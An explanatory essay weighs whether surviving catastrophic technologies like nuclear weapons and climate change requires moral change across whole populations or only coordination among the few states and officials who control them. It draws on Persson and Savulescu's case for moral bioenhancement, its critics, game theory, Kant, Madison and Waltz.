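# Whether governing catastrophic technology requires population-wide moral change or only elite coordination

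## What is the disagreement about?

Nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases can both do harm on a global scale, but far fewer people control nuclear weapons than emit greenhouse gases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimated that armed forces had about 9,745 nuclear warheads available for use in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States owned around 83 per cent of them. Seven other states own the rest, in much smaller arsenals. New START, the treaty that capped the Russian and US arsenals, expired in February 2026.

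Nearly everybody contributes to carbon dioxide emissions. The Global Carbon Budget, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels for the year, a little under five tonnes for each person alive, and no one person's share makes a noticeable difference to the climate. But a few authorities matter a good deal, because the territories of China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce 59 per cent of fossil emissions, according to the shares in *Global carbon budget* (2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

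Some philosophers hold that people in general must become morally better if humanity is to survive its own technology. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2013), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that it is urgent to improve humanity to the point where it can handle that technology responsibly. Others reply that the dangers depend on what a small number of states, firms, scientists and officials do, and that institutions can shape their conduct whether or not anybody's character improves. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether drugs and genetic changes are an acceptable way to make people better. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 publications and sorted their arguments into six clusters, none of which is about how many people would have to change.

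### The main terms

A *catastrophic technology* is one whose use, misuse or accidental effects could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) counts an event as devastating civilisation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (roughly 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance. For climate change to be that bad, he imagines warming of 15 or 20 °C, whereas ordinary forecasts are nearer 3 °C. Climate change is still relevant because it is the clearest real case of a harm to which billions of people each contribute a little.

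Persson and Savulescu use a much stricter term, *ultimate harm*, which means making worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. A nuclear war that killed two billion people and left the others to rebuild would easily pass Bostrom's threshold but would not be ultimate harm. The difference matters when someone uses the size of the danger to justify a remedy, because a measure that seems proportionate for preventing the end of all worthwhile life may seem excessive for preventing a disaster from which people recover.

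*Moral bioenhancement* is the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means to make people's motives or conduct morally better. People disagree about what "better" means, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) lists this among the standing objections to the idea. One way to avoid this objection is to use a deliberately minimal definition. In *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017), an intervention counts as moral enhancement if it makes a person more likely to consider someone else's welfare in one situation, without making them less likely to do so in another situation or for another person.

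*Population-wide moral change* is a lasting change in the moral motives of most people in a society or the world, by any means, including schooling and religion. It differs from bioenhancement, since a society could change its morals completely without using pills. Doctors could also treat a small group of patients without changing the general public. Specker and colleagues recommend something close to this when they call for work on "moral pathologies" instead of speculation about enhancing all of humanity. Proving that moral pills will never work would therefore leave open whether most people have to change.

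*Elite coordination* is agreement and mutual restraint among the few states, firms, scientists or officials who control a technology. "Elite" refers to their position, not their merit. Examples include a treaty between two governments and a pact among physicists not to publish.

### Why restraint is hard even when everyone wants it

Both camps have to deal with the *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Game theorists call the two-player version the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to State A and the second is its value to State B.

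| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **State A builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back and 3 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the same trap exists with any payoffs that rank defecting alone first, joint cooperation second, joint defection third, and cooperating alone last. Each state needs to know only its own payoffs to see that building is better for it.

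The same structure holds with more players. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit of an economics textbook, gives the example of four farmers who can each pay towards a shared irrigation system. One farmer, Kim, is better off by 2 if she keeps her money, however many of the others pay. Yet each farmer gets 22 if all four pay and nothing if nobody does. The eight billion people who benefit from a stable climate face the same temptation to leave the effort to others, with the added difficulty that nobody can monitor everyone else.

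The two sides of the disagreement correspond to two broad ways out. One is to change what the players care about. CORE Econ models climate policy as a game between China and the United States, first with self-interested governments and then with governments that dislike unequal burdens and reciprocate. In the second version, restricting emissions becomes the best response to a rival who restricts. But carrying on as usual is still the best response to a rival who does the same, so two fair-minded governments can still get stuck if each expects the other not to restrict. Better motives therefore make cooperation stable once it exists but don't guarantee that it starts.

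The other way is to leave motives alone and change the consequences. If the numbers in the table are treated as amounts, and an outside body can fine any state 2 points for building the weapon, then building brings A either 1 or −1, depending on B, while holding back brings 2 or 0. Holding back is now better for A whatever B does. But sovereign states have no reliable outside body to fine them, and somebody would have to want one enough to create it. CORE Econ's *Climate negotiations* presents social norms, regard for other people and suitable institutions as a joint remedy, which is probably the sensible default. People still disagree about how much the institutions depend on social norms and regard for others, and about who needs to have them.

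### Three questions that get mixed up

"From whom" has at least three meanings. It can refer to the people able to cause the harm, whom Bostrom calls *empowered actors* whether or not they want to cause it. It can also refer to the people able to prevent the harm, or to the people whose consent the preventers need before they can act.

The people who could cause a catastrophe, those who could prevent it, and those who must consent to the preventive measures can be different groups. If anyone with basic training in biology could make a deadly virus from synthetic DNA, the first group would be large and scattered, and would include students and hobbyists. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, and that the public should not be free to buy DNA synthesis machines. Under that arrangement, a few managers and inspectors could prevent the harm.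 Restricting the machines would require the consent of legislators and, in a democracy, of the voters who can remove them. If the machines are on open sale, it is true that "everyone" in the first group must behave well. Once the companies control the supply, safety depends much less on the behaviour of a student with bad intentions and a great deal on that of the companies.

The public's consent can also be hard to ask for when explaining the danger would increase it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A government that discovered this might want to ban all nuclear physics research. It would face legal and political challenges, and it could not answer them by explaining its reasons in detail, because doing so would reveal how to make the bomb.

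Writers in this debate do not always distinguish the three questions. Persson and Savulescu begin their 2013 paper with the first, noting that the power to destroy life on Earth may spread from a few states to perhaps millions of people. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), they rely on the third when they say that the difficulty in democracies is getting voters to elect politicians who will propose the right institutions. Both claims may be true, but they concern different people and different dangers, deliberate misuse in the 2013 paper and problems such as climate change in the 2017 one. A solution to the first problem, such as locking up plutonium, would therefore not help with voters who refuse to pay for clean energy.

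### The argument from slowness

The case for changing whole populations draws much of its urgency from a comparison of speeds. Persson and Savulescu suggest that moral improvement since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates has been small beside technological progress, and infer that humanity must speed it up. Set out in steps, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Technology that can cause a catastrophe advances quickly.
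2. The moral motives of most people change slowly.
3. Safety from that technology depends on the moral motives of most people.
4. Therefore, as the technology advances, the danger grows.

The first premise is fairly secure, although a technology can become more powerful without becoming available to more people. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and eighty-one years after the first explosion only nine states have one. The second premise is more open to doubt. Persson and Savulescu concede in their 2017 paper that moral concern has widened over the last couple of centuries, but add that shortages of water and land could reverse the gain.

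The third premise needs examining because the first two alone only compare two rates of change, which doesn't establish any danger. If safety depends on a few dozen officials in each of nine governments, then most people would not have to change, and what matters is how fast those officials and their successors can learn restraint and build the means to enforce it.

Much of the disagreement also concerns what "depends on" means. It might mean that the world cannot be safe unless most people improve morally, or only that it would be safer if they did. The weaker claim is hard to deny, but it does not show that population-wide moral change is required, because other things would also make the world safer, and some may be quicker. The stronger claim would support that conclusion, but it needs a separate defence for each kind of technology. Persson and Savulescu claim that moral improvement is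 necessary for safety from weapons of mass destruction. They do not say it would be enough, since careless or incompetent people can also cause disasters.

### Between everyone and a few

The most demanding version of the third premise requires moral change in every person. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) attributes to Persson and Savulescu's early work the view that treatment would have to be universal and compulsory, because the people most likely to cause ultimate harm are the least likely to volunteer. The two philosophers have since moved away from this view. It goes much further than population-wide moral change, which requires change only in most people and could leave the dangerous ones unchanged.

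Moral change might be needed only in a *majority of voters*, a smaller group than the whole population. Persson and Savulescu argue that, unless attitudes change, most voters in affluent democracies are unlikely to support governments that force them to make sacrifices for the global poor and for future generations. This argument does not require change in children or in anyone the majority can outvote. It also does not cover states where voters do not choose the government, such as China, the largest emitter of carbon dioxide.

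A *committed minority* is a still smaller group, well short of half the population, whose persistence can shift a norm or a policy. Its members need to make a subject hard for officials to ignore, but they do not have to convert the rest of the public, which can remain indifferent as long as it does not push back. Persistence does not prove good judgement, since a minority may be just as stubborn in demanding a dangerous technology as in opposing one.

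A *profession* can be small enough for its members to know one another by name. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on it. For a short time the relevant population was a few physicists, whose scruples could make a real difference to how soon others learned what they knew. After the war many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control of atomic energy, but, as Bostrom recounts, their views carried little weight because governments had by then taken control of nuclear policy.

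## Why do some philosophers say that whole populations must change?

In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, the closing chapter of their book *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) give two reasons why moral change would have to reach far beyond a profession or a circle of officials. First, as weapons become easier to make, a handful of malicious people in a population of billions could kill enormous numbers of people. Second, democracies will not adopt costly policies on problems such as climate change unless most of their citizens care about strangers and about people who do not yet exist.

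Both arguments conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, but they require different changes. A man who wants to release a deadly virus has to lose the wish to kill, whereas a voter who objects to fuel taxes has to care somewhat more about distant people. Her country can manage even if she doesn't change, as long as enough other voters do.

### Rare attackers

The older argument, about attackers, appeared in 2008 in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. The two philosophers worried that drugs or implants for improving intelligence would speed up science, and so sooner put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. The bioethicist John Harris (2010) quotes the argument at length in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* to attack it. Its central step is that even if only a tiny fraction of humanity is immoral enough to want to cause harm on that scale, a population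 as large as the Earth's is bound to include some such people unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement. Harming is also easier than benefiting, according to *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, because ending a life requires removing only one of the many conditions it depends on, while preserving it requires keeping them all in place.

The argument that everyone must change because a tiny fraction of people are dangerous depends on nobody being able to identify those people in advance. If a government knew who they were, it could watch or treat them and leave everyone else alone. In the passage Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu mention two alternatives to enhancing humanity, a drastic cut in population and mass genetic screening and selection. They set both aside because they see no morally acceptable way of doing either effectively enough.

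Persson and Savulescu argue that violence could kill more people even if it became less common. The psychologist Steven Pinker has documented declines in murder, large wars and cruel punishments, and they accept that the share of people who die violently has fallen a long way since prehistory. But the number of victims depends on both how often people try to kill and how many die each time. If attempts fell by nine-tenths while the deaths from a typical attempt rose a hundredfold, ten times as many people would die. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the murder rate, but it does not establish how likely an attempt at mass killing is, or that better morals are the best protection against one.

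### Reluctant voters

Drawing on the geographer Jared Diamond, Persson and Savulescu say that societies that survived ecological threats without taking over new land were either so small that everyone knew everyone else, or under a wise ruler with power over the whole territory. Neither condition holds for the people who share the Earth's resources. Persson and Savulescu think that understanding the danger might be enough to change the behaviour of a minority, and that a government made up of such people could act on what it knew. But for a democracy to act, "the majority has to be converted".

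These philosophers trace the majority's reluctance to the conditions in which human morality evolved. For most of the species' history, as *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* describes it, people lived in groups small enough for everybody to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings and the immediate future. Natural selection therefore favoured concern for relatives, friends and people who return favours, but little concern for strangers or the distant future. People's sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and they feel responsible mainly for what they themselves cause, much less for what they let happen or for a small contribution to a joint effect. A driver's exhaust harms large numbers of strangers, decades later, and only in combination with everyone else's, so this inherited morality would give the driver little sense that driving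 was wrong.

Persson and Savulescu give foreign aid as one example. Rich countries have long had the means to end much of the hunger and disease in poor countries, but not the will to use them fully. They also discuss cars that run on hydrogen fuel cells. Few people buy these cars because they are expensive and there is almost nowhere to refuel, but prices will not fall and stations will not be built until more people buy them. Persson and Savulescu conclude that nobody will develop clean technology and put it to full use unless people are willing to make personal sacrifices.

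The car example seems to support a weaker claim. Drivers who care about future generations still can't refuel where there are no stations, and a government that builds stations can make the cars attractive even to drivers who don't care. Persson and Savulescu would answer that taxpayers have to fund the stations, so the argument still depends on voters. But they also doubted that China's government, which has no such voters to win over, would mass-produce clean cars, because the cars would lose money until the infrastructure existed. China has since become the world's largest maker of electric cars, without any obvious moral change in its drivers. It also burns more coal than any other country, as they feared it would.

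They ask less of voters than the phrase "moral enhancement" might suggest. They describe it as a modest extension of common-sense morality, and largely a matter of getting people to do what they already believe is right. They compare the ordinary citizen to a smoker who knows that smoking is harmful but continues out of weakness of will.

### Why not leave it to education?

Schools, religions and parents have long tried to make people better, and Persson and Savulescu think the results are poor because people cannot hand on moral learning as they hand on science. A student can learn in a few months mathematics that took generations to discover, and a calculator lets people use mathematics they don't understand. But moral competence is largely lost when the person who has it dies, so each generation has to be trained again. Persson and Savulescu compare it to artistic skill, which also progresses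 slowly from one generation to the next.

These philosophers distinguish moral doctrine from moral conduct. Doctrine has improved, since people now widely accept that race and sex are morally irrelevant, but conduct lags behind because people have to absorb a doctrine very thoroughly before it governs what they do. They cite how few people live up to doctrines that demand large sacrifices for strangers, and how fast people can return to barbarity when politics allows it. In their view, the wars in the former Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda show hostility to outsiders overcoming a superficial belief in equality.

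The claim that each generation starts moral learning afresh is true of character but much less true of norms. A child who grows up where slavery is illegal does not have to work out again why it is wrong. Harris argues that education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism within a hundred years, and could eventually defeat it without any biological treatment. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that a society's norms shape the people who grow up in it, and that people conform so readily that children raised in a more altruistic environment will probably become more altruistic. Each generation may therefore repeat the training, but from a better starting point than the last. The stronger part of their case is that moral gains are reversible. A country can lose its tolerance within a few years, while mathematical knowledge seems much harder to lose.

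Harris would put more effort into improving people's reasoning. Pinker suspects that a rise in average intelligence scores, about three points a decade during the twentieth century, helps to explain the decline in violence. Persson and Savulescu agree that reasoning matters a great deal but deny that it is enough, because a traveller in the wilderness who reasoned from self-interest could conclude that he should rob and kill an injured stranger instead of helping him. Reasoning can extend sympathy from one group to another by showing that the differences between them are unimportant, but only if people already feel some sympathy.

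### The concessions

Persson and Savulescu say that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name is practically impossible at present, and may remain so for too long to help with the dangers they describe. The chapter reviews the most promising candidate treatments, and the results are not very encouraging.

One candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding between parents and children. In a 2005 experiment by Kosfeld and collaborators, an investor chose how much money to give a trustee, who received three times that amount and decided how much to send back. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin gave significantly more than those who had inhaled a placebo. De Dreu and colleagues later asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a larger number. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice a person of a different race than one of their own,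 while race made no significant difference to those who had taken a placebo. Taken at face value, these results make oxytocin the wrong kind of drug for voters who care too little about strangers, since it may strengthen loyalties that are already strong. Persson and Savulescu reply that people would have to combine it with reasoning that undermines race as a basis for treating others differently.

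Antidepressants that raise the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, are another candidate. In one experiment, people who had taken the antidepressant citalopram divided money more fairly with a partner. But in another, lowering serotonin made people reject unfair offers more often, which suggests that raising it might make them easier to exploit. It is unclear which change would be an improvement, because a person who refuses an unfair offer might have a stronger sense of justice or just a worse temper.

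Even if a drug worked, Persson and Savulescu say, applying it to enough people, probably hundreds of millions, would be a daunting task. They concede that traditional moral education might play the largest part in changing the majority, and that education or better institutions might succeed before anybody needs the drugs. They later debated how much institutions could achieve alone with the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell. For some of the biases they list, such as the preference for the near future, they know of no remedy except a traditional one. These concessions leave little of the case for drugs in particular, but they don't undermine the claim that most people must change by some means.

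Persson and Savulescu also admit to what they call a bootstrapping problem, since the people who administer moral enhancement would themselves need it. Humans have used many technologies unwisely, and this one would give those in charge influence over everyone else's motives. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry* (2014), argues that any biomedical technique for shaping behaviour and dispositions is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones. Persson and Savulescu regard using moral enhancement wisely as the greatest difficulty they face, and answer only that too much pessimism might lead people to abandon the research too early.

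Near the end of the chapter, they concede that moral enhancement could not realistically prevent a small number of "morally warped individuals" from using powerful technology to do harm. They therefore want extensive state surveillance, even though it would reduce privacy, and limits on publishing research that terrorists could use. The concession does the most damage to the argument about attackers, because those few individuals were the reason for enhancing everybody in the first place. If surveillance has to stop the last few attackers whether or not the population improves, enhancement can at best reduce the number whom the police must find. That might help a good deal, depending on how many attackers there are and how many the police would miss, but it does not show that safety depends on everyone's morals.

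In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend their best-known thought experiment, the God Machine. This imaginary computer monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when somebody is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder or torture, either by changing the person's mind or by making them forget the plan. It would stop a lone attacker through perfect surveillance and interference, but the attacker's motives could stay as bad as ever until the moment of decision. Persson and Savulescu accept that such a mechanism is not moral enhancement, because it does not strengthen the wish to do right.

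### From compulsion to caution

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that any safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water". This makes some sense as long as the worry is about rare attackers, because a voluntary programme would attract conscientious people and miss the potential murderers it most needed to treat.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić objected that compulsory enhancement would deprive people of the freedom to choose to act well, which he considers an essential part of human life. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports that he regards this loss as itself a form of ultimate harm. On Persson and Savulescu's definition, that would be true only if life without this freedom were not worth living at all, which is a strong claim. In their 2013 reply to him, they still defended compulsion. They said that nobody has unlimited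 freedom of the will, and that some restrictions people never chose, such as the ordinary aversion to hurting others, are good for them.

Their tone had already changed by then. The 2012 chapter presents moral bioenhancement as one possible way out among several, which nobody should rule out without good reason. By 2016 they called it a "long and difficult" way that may be necessary. It is less clear whether they have changed their minds about consent. In 2012 they still held that some children should undergo moral bioenhancement without agreeing to it, as children now do with moral education.

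Others still argue for compulsion. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, describes one advocate who thinks a voluntary system will not work because the people to worry about are those with no interest in becoming better. The same piece raises the question of whether a government should even tell people they had received the treatment, given how many resist measles vaccines and fluoridated water.

Whether the people who most need enhancement would take it depends a good deal on which argument for it is being made. A would-be mass murderer has no reason to volunteer, but someone who is ashamed of doing less for the global poor than she believes she should might well want help, as many smokers do. Persson and Savulescu similarly distinguish people whose moral motivation is too weak from people near the psychopathic end of the spectrum who feel no sympathy. Even people who want help might not take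 a drug for it. Specker and colleagues' review includes one author's remark that the public seems unlikely to accept a programme of genetic virtue.

The same difficulty arises in politics. Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* that if people are morally deficient, it is hard to see who would design the programme and start it. Voters who will not pay a fuel tax for the sake of strangers would have to approve public spending to make themselves care about strangers. They could do so, since people sometimes vote for rules that bind them later. Persson and Savulescu imagine a gradual process in which a little enhancement wins support for reforms, which then work alongside further enhancement, but people as they are now would still have to take the first step.

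### Could partial uptake be enough?

In *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, the ethicist R. B. Gibson argues that a voluntary programme might be enough because conduct spreads from person to person, somewhat as infections do. The case for compulsion included only an enhancer's direct effect on the person who takes it. A vaccine also protects people who never had it, because there are fewer hosts who could infect them. Gibson suggests that enhanced people would likewise stop passing on bad conduct, and that the rest would pick up better habits from those around them.

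The idea depends on a threshold from epidemiology. Suppose one infected person would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, the same person infects only about *R*(1 − *p*) others. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 4, more than three-quarters of the population must be immune.

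Nobody has measured *R* for conduct that could lead to ultimate harm. Gibson accepts that the threshold may be impossible to identify, or so high that only compulsion could reach it. It could even be unreachable. If *R* were 4 and an enhancer worked in only 60 per cent of people, treating everyone would leave 40 per cent susceptible, and each instance of bad conduct would still lead to 1.6 more.

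Some of the evidence that conduct is contagious concerns fairly mild behaviour. Gibson cites research by Foulk and colleagues (2016) reporting that rudeness in organisations can spread to people who never dealt with the person who started it. Gibson also mentions models of how terrorist ideas and violent crime spread. Rudeness at work is far less serious than an attempt to destroy civilisation, and the same mechanism may not operate in both cases.

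Suppose that it does, and that enhancement has brought the average number of new imitators per offender down to *r*, which is less than 1. Anyone who turns to violence independently then starts a chain of imitators that eventually dies out. The average chain, including the person who started it, has 1/(1 − *r*) members, which is ten if *r* is 0.9 and two if *r* is 0.5. Lowering *r* further removes more imitators, but the average never falls below one because the person who started the chain did not copy anyone. This would be a very good result for burglary, but not for a weapon with which one person can kill millions, because the first attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

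Gibson concedes that herd immunity would not directly stop small groups or individuals set on causing ultimate harm, and that societies would still need police and counterterrorism agencies. The hope is that these agencies would have fewer people to look for. That seems reasonable for attackers who take their aims or methods from a movement, but herd immunity offers much less protection against someone who acts alone out of a private grievance, using methods from published papers.

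The model is more useful for the argument about voters. Opinions about taxes and strangers do spread through conversation and conformity, and a policy can win a democratic vote without everyone's support. If 40 per cent of voters already accepted a costly climate policy, and every three people converted by a programme led one more to accept it, converting 9 per cent of voters directly would raise support to 52 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how partial uptake could decide an election and still leave the danger from a lone attacker almost unchanged. Whether most voters are as unwilling as Persson and Savulescu suppose is an empirical question.

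Gibson also acknowledges that volunteers would be hard to find, and notes that governments increasingly struggle to maintain vaccination rates. Rakić has suggested that people might volunteer because moral people tend to be happier. Gibson finds this unconvincing because the public had doubts even about a COVID-19 vaccine, which more obviously benefited the person taking it.

### Can a government alter the voters who elect it?

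Persson and Savulescu want democracies to solve these problems and remain democracies. But a democratic government gets its authority from the will of its citizens. If it gives them drugs until most of them support its policies, their support no longer authorises anything, because the government produced it. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters favour a carbon tax, the state medicates the population, and 60 per cent then vote for the tax. The vote is evidence that the treatment worked, but not that the citizens consent in the sense that democracy requires, since a government with different aims could have used a similar method to get the opposite result.

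This objection applies even if the tax is a good idea and the old views were foolish, because the right to hold opinions without interference covers foolish opinions too. It is strongest against compulsory or secret treatment. If adults freely chose enhancement, knowing what it did, their later votes would still be their own, much as they are for people who take up a religion or go into therapy. The objection also would not apply to treating only candidates for high office, since that would leave the voters' will unchanged.

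Persson and Savulescu reply that states already shape their future voters. Schools teach children to share and to keep promises without asking for their consent, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree as adults. If that is legitimate, Persson and Savulescu see no reason to treat an equally effective biomedical method differently. They add that people who grew up with the treatment would be unlikely to regret it, and that stronger moral motivation would extend people's freedom by helping them overcome impulses that stop them doing what they think right.

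The comparison with moral education works best for small children. Liberals already oppose governments re-educating adults without their consent. The methods also differ. As children grow older, teaching them morality increasingly means giving them reasons, which they can question or reject, and teenagers sometimes persuade their parents that the parents were wrong. A pill would change people without giving them reasons they could dispute. Persson and Savulescu partly answer this objection by saying that the enhancement they have in mind would make people feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, without replacing their judgement. But someone would still have decided for voters how much weight those reasons should carry.

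They are willing to limit democracy in at least one imaginary case. They suggest that an elected assembly could review how the God Machine works and decide borderline cases, such as whether a common minor offence had become serious enough to prevent. But killing and torturing innocent people would always be forbidden, and the machine would interfere with the minds of any members who were about to vote to allow it. They defend this by pointing out that democracies are fallible, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933. Most constitutions also protect some rights from an ordinary majority, but they do this by making certain votes ineffective, and legislators remain free to cast them.

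Restricting the programme to children would make the analogy with education as close as possible, but it would considerably delay the programme's effects. Five-year-olds who began treatment in 2026 would first vote in about 2039, and it would take several more decades for treated people to make up half the electorate.

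## Could good institutions work without better people?

If laws and treaties could make people behave well enough without changing their morals, nobody would have to wait decades for a better electorate. Philosophers have defended versions of this idea for centuries, most famously Immanuel Kant. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on how to end war, Kant claims that the problem of organising a state "can be solved even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent".

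### Devils and angels

Kant argued that a republic could work even among selfish people, against those who thought it required a nation of angels. He imagines a large number of rational beings who all need general laws to survive, although each would secretly like to be exempt. His solution is a constitution under which their selfish aims check one another, so that in public they act as if they had no such aims. A thief who votes for laws against theft because he has property of his own would be a good citizen in this sense without being a good person.

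Kant's claim about a nation of devils holds only if the devils want to survive and a government can punish them. Someone willing to die while releasing a virus does not meet the first condition. Bark argues in *Evil, yet righteous* (2025) that coercion through positive law, the law a state has enacted, is pivotal to Kant's thesis.

Devils who would obey a constitution might still lack the motivation to set one up and maintain it. Arango examines this question in *Kantian Republicanism* and concludes that the best reasons seem to favour Kant, but that Kant needs to be more precise about what maintains such a constitution. The judges in a nation of devils would also be devils, for instance, so each would need somebody with both the power and a selfish reason to stop him taking bribes.

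James Madison addressed how to control those who govern in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. If men were angels, he wrote, no government would be necessary, and if angels governed men, government would need no controls. He proposed giving the members of each branch of government both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. A senator who cares only about his own importance will still defend the Senate's powers against the president. But Madison called these devices "auxiliary precautions" and said that the primary control on a government was its dependence on the people. In *Federalist 55* he wrote that republican government presupposes good qualities in people to a higher degree than any other form.

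Madison's arrangement is also better at stopping governments than at getting them to act. Branches that can block each other make it harder for a president to seize power, but also for a legislature to pass a carbon tax. This trade makes sense only if rash government action is a greater danger than inaction.

Kant treated relations between states separately, because states have no government above them. *Kant's Theory of Peace* (Kleingeld 2006) recounts that in the 1780s he wanted a federation that could enforce its laws on its members, but by 1795 he was recommending a voluntary league without that power. Kleingeld thinks he kept the federation as his ultimate ideal, but believed that forcing a state to join would override the political autonomy of its citizens. Peace would depend largely on selfish motives, since war interrupts trade and the citizens of a republic have to pay for it. Kant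 admitted that such a peace was fragile. Despite his passage about devils, he thought it could become permanent only if people became better by coming to see it as right, which he expected them to do gradually as they lived under it.

The record of republics only partly supports Kant's argument that selfish motives would make their citizens reluctant to go to war. Democracies have hardly ever fought one another, though scholars disagree about why. But Kleingeld notes that democracies are no less prone to war with non-democracies than non-democracies are with each other. The citizens of a powerful country may expect to lose little in a war against a weak one.

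### Why peaceful governments might still arm

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels. The first is human nature, such as aggression or selfishness. The second is the way particular states are organised, as when a dictator starts a war to stay in power. The third is international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from each other. Waltz thought that particular leaders and governments start wars, and that under anarchy nothing reliably prevents them from doing so.

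Araujo (2016), in *Redesenhando a natureza humana*, uses this scheme to argue against moral bioenhancement. Araujo argues that its advocates have revived the explanation from human nature without noticing that Waltz and others have criticized it. However kind people became, each government would still be responsible for its own citizens' safety and could not rely on anyone else to protect them. It would therefore face a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Araujo concludes that moral enhancement would not make nuclear war, bioterrorism or cyberattacks less likely while humanity remains divided into sovereign states.

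In a small example of how this could happen, two governments, A and B, care only about keeping their own citizens safe, and neither wants to conquer the other. The first number in each cell is the safety of A's citizens, and the second is the safety of B's.

| | Government B holds back | Government B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Government A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Government A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

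In this game, both states do best if neither arms, because weapons are expensive and can go off by accident. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does best by arming while its rival holds back. But being the only unarmed state is still a disaster. If state A thinks there is an even chance that state B will hold back, then holding back gives A's citizens an average payoff of 2, and arming gives them 2.5. A therefore arms, and so does B if it reasons in the same way. Holding back is the better choice for A only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will do the same.

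Now suppose that A's government also cares about B's citizens, and counts each point of their safety as worth *w* points of its own citizens' safety. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. Holding back is then worth *p*(4 + 4*w*) + (1 − *p*)3*w* to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(2 + 2*w*). Holding back is better when

*p* > (2 − *w*) / (3(1 + *w*)).

If A has no concern for foreigners, it must be two-thirds sure that B will hold back before it does the same, as before. At even odds, A holds back if *w* is above 0.2, so a government that gave foreigners a quarter of the weight of its own citizens would hold back. An impartial government, for which *w* is 1, would need to be only one-sixth sure that B will hold back. But even an impartial government would arm if it were certain that B was arming, because one defenceless country and one armed one have less total safety (3) than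 two armed countries (4). To hold back in that case, A would have to care more than twice as much about foreigners as about its own citizens.

On these invented numbers, Araujo is right that good motives cannot guarantee an escape, but they do reduce the trust each side needs. Inspections could achieve the same result by increasing trust instead. If inspectors raised A's confidence in B from one-half to three-quarters, A would hold back even if it didn't care about foreigners at all.

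Better motives help more against greed than against fear. With the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, any *w* above one-half makes holding back the better choice whatever the other side does. But if only A became this generous, a selfish B would build and A would get the worst outcome. Araujo similarly worries that cooperative individuals are easier to exploit, which gives those who are not yet cooperative a reason to refuse enhancement. Armies and terrorist groups might welcome drugs that strengthened trust among their own members. Rivals could even compete over enhancement itself. McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, argues that the fear of falling behind an adversary in technologies that alter human beings produces its own security dilemma.

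Araujo's main historical example is a false alarm in January 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile about five minutes from Moscow. By the time the mistake became clear, President Boris Yeltsin had the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear attack in front of him. Araujo argues that even a morally enhanced Yeltsin, with minutes to decide and unreliable information, might have given the order. He might have, but a president who gave real weight to foreign lives would surely want more certainty before ending millions of them, especially since retaliation would not have saved Moscow.

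Anarchy explains private attacks less well than state behavior, because it gives states a reason to arm against each other but gives a small group no reason to release a pathogen. Araujo links anarchy to private attacks by arguing that the system of separate states keeps governments from effectively sharing information about terrorists and controlling weapons. That seems right, but the attackers' motives are still part of the explanation.

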